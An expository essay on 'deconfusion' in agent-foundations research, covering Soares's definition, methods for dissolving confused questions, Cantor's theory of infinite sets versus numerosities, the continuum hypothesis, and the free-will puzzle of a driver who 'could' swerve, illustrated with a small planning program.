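# Deconfusion in agent foundations: dissolving a confused question or finding its right answer

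## What deconfusion is, and three ways to settle a confused question

Deconfusion is research that aims to help people think coherently about a subject. Unlike most research, it starts from a question that people don't yet understand. They contradict themselves when they try to answer it, argue past one another, or find good reasons against every answer on offer. The name comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced AI. Philosophers and mathematicians were doing this kind of work long before it had that name, on subjects unrelated to computers.

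MIRI needed the word because it worked in agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and how they should reason and choose. The field is pursued with a view to AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose goals are the ones people intended. Textbook accounts of rational choice place the agent outside the world it acts on, like a person playing a video game. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), the MIRI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call such an agent Alexei and contrast him with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on. Emmy will end up taking exactly one action, so it is unclear what it means for her to choose an action that is better than the rest. She is also smaller than her world, so she cannot store even one complete, accurate description of it, whereas the standard Bayesian account of learning starts with many complete descriptions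 and eliminates those that observations contradict. More data about Emmy would not help much with either problem, because the difficulty is to say what a solution would look like.

### Soares's definition

Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, defined deconfusion in a research update as making it so that a person can "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Most later writers quote this definition. His main example is infinity. Students today avoid confusions about infinity that the best mathematicians of 1700 fell into, because they can use concepts that Georg Cantor and others worked out in between. They can do this without being as clever as Cantor, and Soares thinks a large part of deconfusion's value is that people can pass it on to others.

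Soares makes the same point with examples from physics and mathematics. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena by following an intuition he could convey only in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and found a mathematical language that, as Soares puts it, expresses all of it in three lines. Archimedes did useful work in what is now calculus, but he had no simple formal method to pass on, and the subject made little progress for well over a thousand years. In each case, somebody held mostly correct intuitions for a long time, and the field grew quickly only after somebody else made them precise.

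People can use the definition to test whether they are confused. Soares applies it to the words "optimization" and "aiming". He reports that he could not explain what he means by them without taking great care to avoid nonsense, and infers that he is still confused. He also asks what it means to reason about the real world, which a chess or Go program seems not to do, since it reasons only about a board. Reasoning about the world cannot require considering reality, as described by its physical equations, as one of the possibilities, because ancient humans reasoned about the world perfectly well without the idea that such equations exist. Perhaps it requires an inner model that somehow represents the whole of reality, but then it is unclear why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as such a model and a chessboard does not. Soares offers no answer, and he suspects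 that these questions are themselves confused.

Soares therefore valued results like logical induction, which MIRI had by then produced, as evidence that somebody had become less confused, rather than for the engineering they make possible. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Even if nobody ever runs it on a computer, it offers a clue to why mathematicians sensibly say "probably" about a theorem. Thomas Kwa, who worked at MIRI in 2022 and 2023, makes a related distinction in the comments on *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience*, where he treats deconfusion as what one invests effort in and theory as what results.

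One worry is that progress in deconfusion is hard to verify. An engine that runs shows that its builder understood something. A theorem that nobody uses shows that its premises entail its conclusion, but it takes a further argument to establish that anybody is less confused about the subject that prompted it. Soares conceded most of this when he said that outsiders had to judge MIRI's progress mainly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding makes possible. The essay *confusion isn't going away* raises a different difficulty, which is how to measure confusion. It argues that people's interests grow along with their understanding and that people gravitate to the places where they are still confused, so the amount of confusion around the questions that interest them may never shrink. The essay allows that other reasonable measures would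 give different results. That seems right, and it suggests asking about one question at a time. It is easier to tell whether anyone still gets into trouble by subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation than whether humanity is less confused overall.

The *Deconfusion* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the debate about agent foundations takes place, gives the word a narrow use, for a branch of AI alignment research, and a broad use that applies to any domain. The broad use is more helpful for working out what counts as success, because the clearest cases lie outside AI.

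### One right answer, several, or none

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) briefly describes the method in practice. Kwa had spent a year on a small team that Soares loosely mentored. He says a large part of Soares's approach is to take two conflicting intuitions, that X is possible and that X is impossible, then explore concrete cases and try to prove theorems until the conflict goes away.

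The description leaves open what resolving the tension looks like. A commenter under *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* wrote that becoming deconfused can mean finding the one right answer, finding that there is more than one, or finding that there are none. The commenter complained that people had looked for a single right answer on free will and the theory of rational choice without first checking that one existed. Feeling unconfused proves nothing, the commenter argued, because a person who can see only one solution will feel that way.

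The Monty Hall problem has one right answer once its rules are explicit. A contestant picks one of three doors, behind one of which is a car. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens a different door that hides a goat, then offers the contestant a swap. Swapping wins two times in three, because the first pick is right one time in three. Many people feel certain that the odds are even because two doors are still closed. This intuition rests on a hidden assumption that the host's action carries no information about the door he left shut. Even odds would be correct if he had opened one of the other two doors at random and happened to reveal a goat. The intuition is therefore right for a similar problem but wrong for this one.

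"There is no right answer" is a slipperier verdict, because it covers at least three different discoveries.

A question may presuppose something false. In the 1880s physicists wanted to know how fast the Earth moves through the ether, the medium thought to carry light. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley built an instrument to measure the speed and found no sign of this motion. After Einstein's work of 1905 physicists stopped looking, because their best theory of light did not require an ether. No speed would have been the right answer, not even zero, if zero means that the Earth is at rest in a real ether.

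Or the question may depend on a concept that is too indefinite to give it an answer. *Why There Is No Answer to Your Philosophical Question* asks whether Dwayne Johnson, a former wrestler whose films have made fortunes, is a great actor. "Great actor" has several meanings, and nobody can answer until they know which one is meant. If the asker can say which, the question simply has different right answers under different definitions. But people often do not know what they mean, and then there may be no fact about which meaning they intended.

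The paradox of the heap is a harder example. Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but removing enough grains one at a time leaves a single grain, which is not a heap. *Dissolving the question*, an entry in an online glossary, explains the paradox by saying that "heap" is one word for two concepts. This explanation seems wrong, because the paradox arises from usage never having fixed how many grains make a heap, and splitting the word in two would produce two words that each have a vague boundary.

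The remaining possibility is that the question asks for something whose requirements cannot all be met. Suppose three voters rank three options. One ranks them A, B, C; another B, C, A; and the last C, A, B. Which option does the majority like best? Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the best option has to be one that no majority would trade for another, there isn't one, even though nothing in the question is vague and the voters and their rankings all exist. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, ranking each pair of options only by how the voters rank that pair, and giving no single voter the power to dictate.

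These discoveries should be kept apart because they call for different next steps. People can drop a question about the ether. They can make "heap" precise in whatever way suits their purpose, as a builder's merchant does in a price list. With Arrow's theorem, they have to give up at least one of its conditions and will disagree about which, so the serious argument may start once they learn that there is no right answer.

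### The falling tree

The standard example of a question with several right answers is the old riddle of whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there to hear it. LessWrong's *Dissolving the question* resolves it by distinguishing two meanings of "sound". The tree makes a sound if the word means vibration in the air, but not if it means an auditory experience, because nobody is there to have one. The two answers seem to conflict only if we assume that the people giving them mean the same thing by "sound".

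Many people would stop there, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and wrote much of the early material on LessWrong, thinks they should not. *Dissolving the Question* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a series of things a philosopher might do with a puzzle, each wiser than the last. A beginner picks a side and defends it. A more careful philosopher defines the disputed word precisely and then picks a side. A still more careful one argues that the concept is contradictory, or that the question is meaningless because nothing anyone could observe depends on the answer. This last verdict is correct for the falling tree, since the two parties expect the same observations. Yudkowsky objects that it doesn't explain what happens in the minds of people who argue about the tree, some of whom still feel drawn to the question after hearing the proof that it is meaningless.

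His answer is a sketch of a neural network. Each outer unit stands for something observable, and one central unit stands for the category that ties them together. The central unit reduces the number of connections needed. Linking each of n features directly to every other takes n(n − 1)/2 connections, while linking each to a central unit takes n, so twenty features need 20 connections instead of 190. This works well in everyday life because vibrating air and the experience of hearing nearly always occur together, and one unit can stand for both. In the deserted forest, the air vibrates but nobody hears it. Every outer unit has a known value, but the central unit still has not settled into firing or not firing. To someone whose mind works this way, that state feels like an open question about whether there was really a sound.

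Yudkowsky adds that it is better still to understand naive Bayes, a simple statistical method for classifying things, and a toy calculation shows why. The method computes the probability of a category C from features x₁ to xₙ by the rule

P(C | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ P(C) × P(x₁ | C) × … × P(xₙ | C).

Suppose the category "sound" has a starting probability of one half. Air vibrates in 99% of cases of sound and 1% of cases without, and somebody has an experience of hearing in the same proportions. The tree falls, the air vibrates and nobody hears. The weight for "sound" is 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.01, and the weight for "no sound" is 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.99. These are equal, so the method returns a probability of one half, the same as before any observation. A system that reads this number as a measure of its own ignorance will treat the case as if it had observed nothing, even though it already knows all the facts.

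The network is supposed to show how the illusion arises, by taking it apart into pieces that are not themselves confusing. Yudkowsky made up an example of an explanation that doesn't do this, in which people who admitted that an argument was empty used to lose social status, so humans evolved an instinct to go on arguing about words. Even if this were true, it would explain only that the confusion exists, or why it exists, and would leave the illusion itself as a brute fact. LessWrong lists the slide from "how" to "why" as a standard way for an attempt at dissolving a question to fail.

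Yudkowsky says that his explanation is metaphorical and that human neurobiology is surely far more complex, so he offers the form of an account and a plausible first draft, without evidence that brains work this way. His test for having finished is also tricky to apply. He considers a question dissolved when no feeling of a question remains, and he tells readers to treat any leftover dissatisfaction as a loud warning. But he admits that people can feel finished when they have only a satisfying refutation. Some appearances also outlast a correct explanation. Two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions still look unequal to people who know all about the illusion. If some philosophical questions are like that, a lingering feeling of a question need not mean that anything remains to be explained.

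How many right answers a question has is a separate matter from whether anyone has explained why the question is compelling. The Monty Hall problem has one right answer, with a two-line proof, yet plenty of people who accept the proof still feel that the odds should be even. The question of the ether no longer compels anyone who learns modern physics, though nobody had to explain how Victorian brains generated it. Soares's model case looks similar, since Cantor's concepts cleared up a confusion about infinity without any theory of how the mind produced it. So Yudkowsky, in demanding such an explanation, asks for more than deconfusion in Soares's sense strictly requires. The explanation is valuable when people have a convincing refutation but the old intuition keeps coming back, since the intuition may reflect something the refutation missed.

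### Testing whether a dispute is about words

The falling tree is an easy case partly because everyone can see the two meanings once somebody names them. In harder cases the parties deny that they are arguing about words, so a test would help. David Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, starts from the intuitive idea that a dispute is verbal when the two parties agree on the relevant facts about some domain and disagree only about the language for describing it. His opening example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if going round means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then at its side, then behind it, because the squirrel faces him the whole time.

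Chalmers's main test is to ban the disputed term and any close synonym. The parties then look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about the world; if they cannot, it was probably verbal. In the tree example, one party says that the air vibrated and the other says that nobody had an auditory experience. Each accepts what the other has said, so no disagreement remains. A third person might say that the tree makes no sound because air stays still unless somebody is there to listen. That disagreement would survive the ban, and a tape recorder left in the forest would settle it.

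A variant of the test splits the word with subscripts. If sound₁ is vibration and sound₂ is experience, the question becomes whether the parties disagree about sound₁ or about sound₂. They may agree about both. Or they may disagree about the role one of them plays, such as whether a noise ordinance should limit sound₂, in which case they have found a real issue that was obscured by the shared word. Kwa, discussing an exercise about a driver and a cliff in the comments on *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience*, warns against splitting a word and stopping there, because there may still be something to learn from the two intuitions.

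Chalmers points out that some words may be so basic that banning them, as his method requires, leaves no way to express a real disagreement. For example, two people might disagree about whether one ought to lie to spare a friend's feelings. If they can't use "ought", "should", "right", "wrong" or any related word, they may find that they agree about every remaining fact, yet it is hard to believe that they disagreed only about the meaning of words. This matters for decision theory, the study of which option a rational agent should choose, because the disputed word there is "rational", which is closely related to "ought".

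A dispute can also survive the ban without having a right answer. Two physicists in 1880 who disagreed about the Earth's speed through the ether could have replaced "ether" with "the medium that carries light" and continued to disagree, though both falsely assumed that such a medium existed. Chalmers's tests identify disputes in which the parties mean different things. He didn't design them to determine how many answers are right when everyone means the same thing, or to explain why people continue to find a question compelling.

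### Carnap and Wittgenstein

Rudolf Carnap used the term explication for replacing an inexact concept from everyday life or early science with an exact one, as physicists replaced "warm" with temperature. He set out the procedure most fully in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to take its place, exact, fruitful in yielding general laws, and as simple as the other three requirements allow. Carnap held that an explication can be more or less satisfactory, but that it makes no sense to ask whether it is right or wrong, because the old concept was never exact enough to settle the matter.

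That resembles MIRI's habit of answering a vague worry with mathematics, and in practice the two overlap. But explication aims to produce an exact concept, whereas Soares treats the exact concept as evidence of understanding. For him, a formal definition that left its author just as prone to nonsense would be a failure, however exact it was. Carnap also assumes that people can say roughly, with examples, which concept they want to replace, and Soares cannot do this in the chessboard example.

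Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) is closer to Yudkowsky's approach. Wittgenstein compared his methods to therapies, wrote that philosophical problems should disappear completely, and said his aim in philosophy was to show the fly the way out of the fly-bottle. Yudkowsky's demand that no feeling of a question be left over closely resembles this. But Wittgenstein wanted the cure to come from careful description of how people ordinarily use their words, and he ruled out theories and explanations in philosophy, which would exclude both a sketch of a neural network and a theorem. He also held that philosophy leaves everything as it is, including mathematics, whereas MIRI's researchers hoped to produce new mathematics, and Soares's favourite example is a confusion that people resolved by inventing some.

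## The size of infinite sets

Soares's favourite example relies on the theory of infinite sets. A puzzle that Galileo Galilei published in *Two New Sciences* (1638) shows why people needed that theory. Galileo compared the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, … with the squares 1, 4, 9, …. There seem to be fewer squares, because the whole numbers include every square and many other numbers, such as 2, 3 and 5. But each whole number has exactly one square, and each square has exactly one positive root, so the two collections pair off, 1 with 1, 2 with 4, 3 with 9, and so on. Judged by this pairing, there are as many squares as whole numbers.

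Each intuition rests on a general principle about size.

- The part-whole principle: if B contains everything in A and something else besides, then A is smaller than B.
- The pairing principle: A and B are the same size exactly when some one-to-one pairing matches all the members of A with all the members of B.

These principles never conflict over finite sets. If you take one egg out of a box of six, you can't pair the remaining five one-to-one with the original six. The hidden assumption is that the principles must therefore agree about infinite sets too, and the squares show that they don't.

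Mancosu (2009), in *Measuring the Size of Infinite Collections of Natural Numbers*, traces how people relied on each principle long before Galileo. In the ninth century, Thabit ibn Qurra held that the even numbers are exactly half of all numbers, because one of every two consecutive numbers is even. Three centuries earlier, John Philoponus had argued that the world must have a beginning because unequal infinities are absurd. If the world had no beginning, he reasoned, infinitely many people would have lived before Socrates, and adding those born since would give a total greater than infinity.

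Galileo concluded that "equal", "greater" and "less" apply only to finite quantities, so the question of whether there are fewer squares than numbers has no right answer. Parker, in *Philosophical Method and Galileo's Paradox of Infinity* (2009), argues that Galileo was right about the concept he had, because it included both principles and nothing infinite can satisfy both. As with Arrow's theorem, people can respond by giving up one of the principles, but Galileo didn't consider this. He wanted to defend the idea that a line consists of infinitely many indivisible parts against the objection that a longer line would then contain an infinity greater than infinity. His conclusion answered the objection, but it left him unable to say how the number of points in a line relates to its length.

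### Keeping one principle

Bernard Bolzano, a Bohemian mathematician and philosopher, kept the part-whole principle. In *Paradoxes of the Infinite* (1851), he paired every number x between 0 and 5 with a number y between 0 and 12 by the equation 5y = 12x. Since the longer interval contains the shorter one, he concluded that pairing does not prove infinite sets equal in size. But he had no general way to compare two infinite sets when neither contains the other.

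Georg Cantor kept the pairing principle. In his theory, a part can never be larger than the whole, but an infinite set can be the same size as one of its parts. For example, there are as many squares as whole numbers. Cantor also proved that some infinite sets are larger than others, so comparing their sizes is informative.

Suppose somebody claims to have paired the whole numbers with all the real numbers between 0 and 1. The pairing puts the real numbers in a list, and we can write each as an endless decimal. We can then construct a new decimal whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first number, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second number, and so on. (We use only 4s and 5s, because some numbers have two decimal forms, one of which ends in repeating 9s.) The new number differs from every number on the list, so the list was incomplete. The same construction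 works for any list, so there are more real numbers than whole numbers.

This result applied to numbers mathematicians already cared about. The algebraic numbers, which are the solutions of polynomial equations with rational coefficients, can be paired off with the whole numbers, so almost all real numbers are non-algebraic. Before this, non-algebraic numbers had seemed like curiosities.

Cantor wrote in the late 1880s that the whole numbers have "more reality" than the even numbers, since they include the odd ones too, and that this is compatible with the two sets having the same number of members. He did not claim that the part-whole intuition was an illusion. Mancosu observes that Cantor distinguished a set's reality from its number of members but gave no sign that differences in reality could be measured.

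### Eight plus infinity

Nate Soares gives two questions as examples of how he thought about infinity when he was ten. One is "How can 8 plus infinity still be infinity?" The other is what happens if we then subtract infinity from both sides of the equation.

Cantor found that "number" covers two concepts that we must distinguish when we apply them to infinite sets. A cardinal number measures how many members a set has. An ordinal number describes the arrangement of a well-ordered set, which is a set arranged so that every nonempty subset has an earliest member. The distinction hardly matters for finite sets, because if we line up eight marbles in any order, the last one is always the eighth.

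Take the whole numbers, now starting from 0, and write ℵ₀ (aleph-nought) for their cardinal number. Add eight new objects, the letters a to h. We can pair the letters with the numbers 0 to 7, then pair 0 with 8, 1 with 9, and in general n with n + 8. This matches the enlarged set with the original one, so

8 + ℵ₀ = ℵ₀ + 8 = ℵ₀.

With ordinals, it matters where the letters go. The arrangement 0, 1, 2, … is called ω (omega). If the letters go in front, the sequence runs a, b, …, h, 0, 1, 2, …. The sequence never ends, and every member comes up after finitely many steps, so this is the same arrangement as ω with different labels, and 8 + ω = ω. If the letters go at the end, the sequence runs 0, 1, 2, …, a, b, …, h. Unlike ω, this sequence has a last member, h, and a member, a, with infinitely many members before it. It contains a complete copy of ω and then continues, so ω + 8 is larger than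 ω.

Infinity plus eight is larger than infinity for ordinals but not for cardinals, and someone who knows both concepts has nothing left to be puzzled about. The answer to Galileo's question also depends on which concept is used. Parker considers the whole numbers rearranged so that the squares come first: 1, 4, 9, …, 2, 3, 5, 6, …. In this order they form a longer sequence than the squares alone, with ordinal ω + ω instead of ω. In their usual order, they have the same ordinal as the squares. Rearranging either set doesn't change its cardinal number.

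Soares's question about subtraction turns out differently. Subtracting ℵ₀ from both sides of 8 + ℵ₀ = ℵ₀ seems to show that 8 = 0. Removing an infinite set from the whole numbers and counting what is left shows what goes wrong.

| Numbers removed from 0, 1, 2, … | Numbers left | How many are left |
|---|---|---|
| all of them | none | 0 |
| 8 and everything above it | 0 to 7 | 8 |
| the odd numbers | the even numbers | ℵ₀ |

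In every row we started with ℵ₀ numbers and removed ℵ₀ of them. So "ℵ₀ minus ℵ₀" has no right answer, because it assumes that the number left over depends only on how many there were and how many we removed. That assumption holds for finite sets but not here. Once we say which numbers we removed, the question has a right answer.

With ordinals, we can cancel an ω at the front of both sides of an equation, so if ω + x = ω + 8, then x must be 8. We cannot cancel an ω at the end, because 0 + ω, 1 + ω and 8 + ω all equal ω.

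### Was Cantor's choice forced?

Most mathematicians now take "the same size" to mean that the members of two sets can be paired off one to one. The logician Kurt Gödel gave an argument for this in 1947. He reasoned that, whatever "number" means for an infinite set, changing the colours or positions of the objects should not change how many there are. Suppose we can pair the members of a set A with the members of a set B. Then we could, at least in theory, alter each member of A until it was just like its partner in B. The two sets would then be indistinguishable, so they would have the same number of members. Since the alterations don't change the number, the sets must have had the same number before them.

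Mancosu replies that the premise already contains the conclusion, and he supports this with a theory in which the premise is false. In this theory, developed by Vieri Benci, Mauro Di Nasso and Marco Forti, infinite sets have sizes called numerosities, which satisfy the part-whole principle. The numerosity of a set of whole numbers comes from a sequence that counts how many members are no larger than 1, 2, 3, and so on. The set of numbers 1, 2, 3, … gives 1, 2, 3, 4, …. The set of squares gives 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …, reaching 10 at the hundredth place and 100 at the ten-thousandth. We add and multiply numerosities by adding and multiplying these sequences place by place.

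In this theory, two sequences represent the same numerosity if they agree at enough places, and an ultrafilter specifies which sets of places are enough. For any set of places, exactly one of that set and its complement is enough. No finite set is enough. If two sets are each enough, so is the set of places they share, and so is any set that contains either of them. The construction requires a special kind of ultrafilter whose existence the standard axioms of set theory do not prove.

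Błaszczyk's *Galileo's paradox and numerosities* shows, in a simplified version of the theory, that if the whole numbers have numerosity α, the squares have numerosity √α, rounded down to an integer. This is smaller than α, as Galileo's first intuition required. It also extends his observation that squares make up a tenth of the numbers up to 100, a hundredth of those up to 10,000 and a thousandth of those up to a million. Numerosities obey the ordinary laws of arithmetic, so 8 + α is larger than α, and α minus α is 0, as a ten-year-old would expect.

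Gödel's premise fails in this theory because moving the members of an infinite set to different places can change the counts. Mancosu concludes that Cantor's way of extending "number" to the infinite is one coherent way among others. He does not claim that numerosities are as fruitful as cardinals, and he thinks the two theories conflict only if someone insists that both define the same notion of size.

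Parker, in *Set Size and the Part-Whole Principle* (2013), accepts that such theories are coherent but argues that they are nearly useless for measuring how many members a set has. Consider three sets: the even numbers from 0, the odd numbers, and the even numbers from 2. Adding 1 to every member of the first set produces the second, and adding 1 to every member of the second produces the third, so one would expect both steps to affect size in the same way. If neither step changes the size, the first and third sets are the same size, which violates the part-whole principle. If both steps reduce the size, the size of the second set lies strictly between two sizes that differ by a single member. Any theory that ranks all three sets must therefore treat two identical steps differently, and the sets provide no basis for deciding which step should get which treatment.

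In the theory of numerosities, the choice of ultrafilter decides the matter, and also whether the number of whole numbers is odd or even, a question Descartes said he would leave to people who think their own minds are infinite. Benci and Di Nasso suggested adding postulates to remove some of this freedom. Such a postulate could require, for example, that 2, 4, 6, … be exactly half as numerous as 1, 2, 3, …, which would make the odd numbers as numerous as the even numbers from 2. Parker answers that one could as reasonably require 0, 2, 4, … to be half as numerous as 0, 1, 2, …, which would make the odd numbers as numerous as the even numbers from 0.

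His most striking example is a set of points on a circle. It contains a starting point, the point 1 radian (about 57 degrees) further round, the point 1 radian beyond that, and so on for ever. No two points coincide, because a full turn is 2π radians and π is irrational. Rotating the whole set by 1 radian moves each point to where the next one was, so the result is the original set without its starting point. By the part-whole principle, the set has become smaller, even though we only rotated it. A rotation of 44 radians is seven full turns plus about one degree, so turning the original set by that extra degree or so removes its first 44 points.

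The part-whole principle alone produces this result, without ultrafilters or any other detail of numerosities. Leaving some pairs of sets unranked doesn't avoid it, because the principle itself ranks the rotated set below the original. Parker objects that theories of this kind are "either very weak and narrow or arbitrary and misleading", but he doesn't infer that they are false.

Gödel's argument fails despite Parker's objection, because Gödel claimed that pairing had no alternative, and numerosities are one. But mathematicians had good reasons to choose pairing. It gives sizes that don't depend on position, and it led to theorems about the real numbers that nobody had foreseen. Carnap would have called it a successful explication. Cantor's answer is the right one given what most people want from a concept of size, which is a weaker claim than that "as many" had always meant what he took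 it to mean.

### The continuum hypothesis

Cantor's proof that there are more real numbers than whole numbers also raised a question he could not answer: is any set of real numbers larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all real numbers? In 1878 he conjectured that no such set exists, and mathematicians call this the continuum hypothesis.

The standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, do not decide the continuum hypothesis. Gödel showed in 1938 that nobody can refute the hypothesis from these axioms if the axioms are consistent. He described a universe of sets, built in stages from sets definable in terms of earlier stages, in which the axioms and the hypothesis all hold. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that nobody can prove the hypothesis from the axioms either. His method, called forcing, starts from one universe of sets and adds new ones. He used it to add enough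 real numbers to make the hypothesis fail while the axioms still hold.

Parker points out that Cantor's theory still differs from numerosities, whose sizes somebody has to stipulate. The continuum hypothesis is a claim about which sets and pairings exist, and everyone knows what a pairing is. If we knew every fact about sets, we would know whether the hypothesis is true, but we would still have no rule for deciding whether the odd numbers are as numerous as the even numbers from 0. So people can discuss the continuum hypothesis without talking nonsense, which was Soares's test for deconfusion, and still disagree about how many right answers it has.

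Gödel expected the continuum hypothesis to have an answer. He held that the axioms describe a definite reality incompletely, and that better axioms would eventually show the hypothesis to be false. Solomon Feferman argued that it has no answer because it depends on the idea of an arbitrary set of whole numbers, which is inherently vague.

Joel David Hamkins argues in *The Set-Theoretic Multiverse* (2012) that there are many universes of sets, each corresponding to its own concept of set, and that the continuum hypothesis is true in some and false in others. He considers the question settled, because set theorists know in great detail how to move between universes where the hypothesis holds and universes where it fails. On this view, asking whether the hypothesis is true is like asking whether the parallel postulate is true without saying which geometry one means.

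Hamkins also argues against the hope of finding an obviously true axiom that decides the matter. In 1986 Chris Freiling proposed a principle based on throwing darts at the real line. Suppose each real number x is assigned a set A(x) that is no larger than the set of whole numbers, and two darts land at x and y. A set as small as A(x) takes up no length on the line, so the second dart will almost certainly miss it, and by symmetry the first dart will almost certainly miss A(y). This suggests Freiling's principle, that there are always two numbers x and y such that neither lies in the set assigned to the other. But if the continuum hypothesis is true, we can arrange the real numbers in a well-ordered sequence in which each has at most ℵ₀ predecessors. Let A(x) contain x and all its predecessors. Of any two numbers, the earlier one then lies in the set assigned to the later one, so Freiling's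 principle implies that the continuum hypothesis is false.

Few mathematicians accepted this as a refutation. Many objected that the intuition about darts assumes every set has a well-defined probability of being hit, while the axioms imply that some sets have none. Hamkins thinks any such proposal will also be rejected. In his view, set theorists have so much experience with universes where the hypothesis holds and universes where it fails that they will stop finding a principle obvious once they learn it rules out one kind.

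People who expect a single answer reply that the existence of many universes satisfying the axioms shows only that the axioms are weak. The usual axioms of arithmetic also leave some statements about whole numbers undecided, yet few people conclude that there are many equally good versions of the whole numbers. Hamkins is prepared to doubt even that there is a single best version of the whole numbers. His opponents can also point to a 2021 proof by David Asperó and Ralf Schindler. Set theorists had proposed two axioms for different reasons, and the proof showed that one implies the other. Both axioms make the continuum hypothesis false. W. Hugh Woodin had introduced one of them and had once argued that the hypothesis is false, but by then he was working towards a different axiom that would make it true.

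## Free will, and how to keep two conflicting intuitions in view

Asher drove to work along a road beside a cliff and felt able to swerve off it, but didn't. Suppose the universe is deterministic, meaning that its state at one time and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Then Asher could not have swerved, because in that future the car stayed on the road. Both intuitions seem right, but they contradict each other.

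Thomas Kwa's team at MIRI did this exercise during the year Soares mentored them. In the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues, Kwa splits Soares's method into two steps, finding the conflicting intuitions and then probing them. Kwa says people alternate between the steps until they see clearly enough to produce a theory or a testable hypothesis.

Kwa also gives an example from AI research. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley wanted machines to infer people's values from their behaviour. Theorems suggested that this was impossible, because the same behaviour fits many different sets of values. Someone who loses at chess, for example, may be a weak player or may be trying to lose. Yet in practice people get a good idea of what others want by watching them. Kwa says this line of research didn't go anywhere, but he still counts it in the method's favour because the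 researchers moved fairly quickly from confusion to ordinary theory and experiments.

### Two ways to stop too early

Kwa saw the cliff exercise as a confusion about the word "could" rather than an exciting conflict. That reaction is reasonable, and the obvious response is to define the word. In a later comment, he described two ways people who do this stop too early.

They may choose one definition and declare one intuition correct. Suppose they decide that Asher could do only what happens when the deterministic universe runs forward. Asher stays on the road, so Asher could not have swerved. This answer discards the other intuition, along with anything useful in it. Asher neither swerved that morning nor flew to work by flapping both arms, so the chosen definition makes the two equally impossible. But a sensible driver takes more care with the wheel near a cliff, because swerving is an option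 in some way that flying is not.

Alternatively, they may split the word in two. Kwa writes could_A for feeling able to drive off the cliff, and could_B for actually driving off it when the deterministic universe runs forward. Asher could swerve in sense A but not in sense B, so both sides are right. Kwa says that people who stop here have lost the intuitions too, even though Chalmers's subscripts seem to have worked, and compares them to people arguing about whether a taco is a sandwich. Asher's intuition was that swerving was available, which is a claim about the driver, the car and the road. The conflict disappears because could_A replaces that claim with a report that Asher had a certain feeling, which nobody disputed.

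Kwa recommends keeping both intuitions in mind long enough to lay out the assumptions behind each. He thinks someone who did this could reach Yudkowsky's position on free will and then invent functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. Someone who stopped at the two definitions would have no reason to look for such a theory.

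A commenter replied to Kwa that a third sense is missing. Could_C is the counterfactual sense, which concerns what would have happened if something had been different. If Asher had turned the wheel hard towards the cliff, the car would have gone over. This claim neither describes Asher's feelings nor predicts what happens when the universe runs forward. The commenter thought we need could_C unless we are willing to give up counterfactuals altogether, which would be a serious loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists causation, explanation, knowledge, freedom, rationality and harm among the concepts that philosophers have used counterfactuals to analyse. Engineers also rely on counterfactuals when they decide where to put crash barriers.

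### What a planning program has to suppose

*Possibility and Could-ness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) asks readers to explain what it means that a table with three apples on it could have had four, without using "can", "possible" or any similar word. Anyone can check that there are three apples, but it is much harder to say which arrangement of matter makes it true that there could have been four, or how the table would differ if there couldn't. Yudkowsky takes this difficulty as a clue that possibility belongs to the way minds represent the world, and not to apples and tables.

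Yudkowsky then describes how some of the earliest AI planning programs worked. The programmer specifies a starting state, a goal and a set of actions that turn one state into another. One simple method is for the program to search forward from the start and keep a list of the states it has found a route to. He calls these states "reachable". If the program has a route from San Jose to San Francisco, and another from San Francisco to Berkeley, then Berkeley goes on the list. The program has to treat its basic actions as reachable from the outset, because otherwise the search could not begin.

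Marking states as ruled out also saves planners effort, provided they can establish the impossibility without doing the search. For example, a planner might have to cover a five-by-five board with dominoes when one square is missing. If the full board is coloured like a chessboard with dark corners, it has 13 dark squares and 12 light ones. Each domino covers one dark square and one light one. If the missing square is light, 13 dark squares and 11 light ones remain, so no arrangement of dominoes can cover them. A planner that counts the squares can therefore rule out the task without trying any arrangements.

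A small program for Asher's situation has three available moves. It labels each one reachable, computes what would follow from it, scores the result and outputs the highest-scoring move.

| Move | Label | What would follow | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay on the road | reachable | Asher arrives on time | 10 |
| pull over | reachable | Asher arrives late | 6 |
| swerve | reachable | the car goes over the cliff | −1,000 |

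The program outputs "stay on the road". It is deterministic, so it will do the same every time it runs with these inputs, and a programmer who reads the code can say in advance that it will never output "swerve". Even so, the label on "swerve" is not a mistake. The program rejected swerving by working out where it leads, which it could do only by including the move in the search. Marking every move impossible except the one the program will output would not save time, because finding that move requires the search. As Yudkowsky puts it, no decision algorithm can work by directly outputting the only action it can possibly output.

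The label also marks a real difference between swerving and flying. If we change the score of −1,000 to 1,000, the program outputs "swerve". No change to the scores will make it output "fly", because flying is not on its list. The person who chose a single definition of "could" had discarded this difference.

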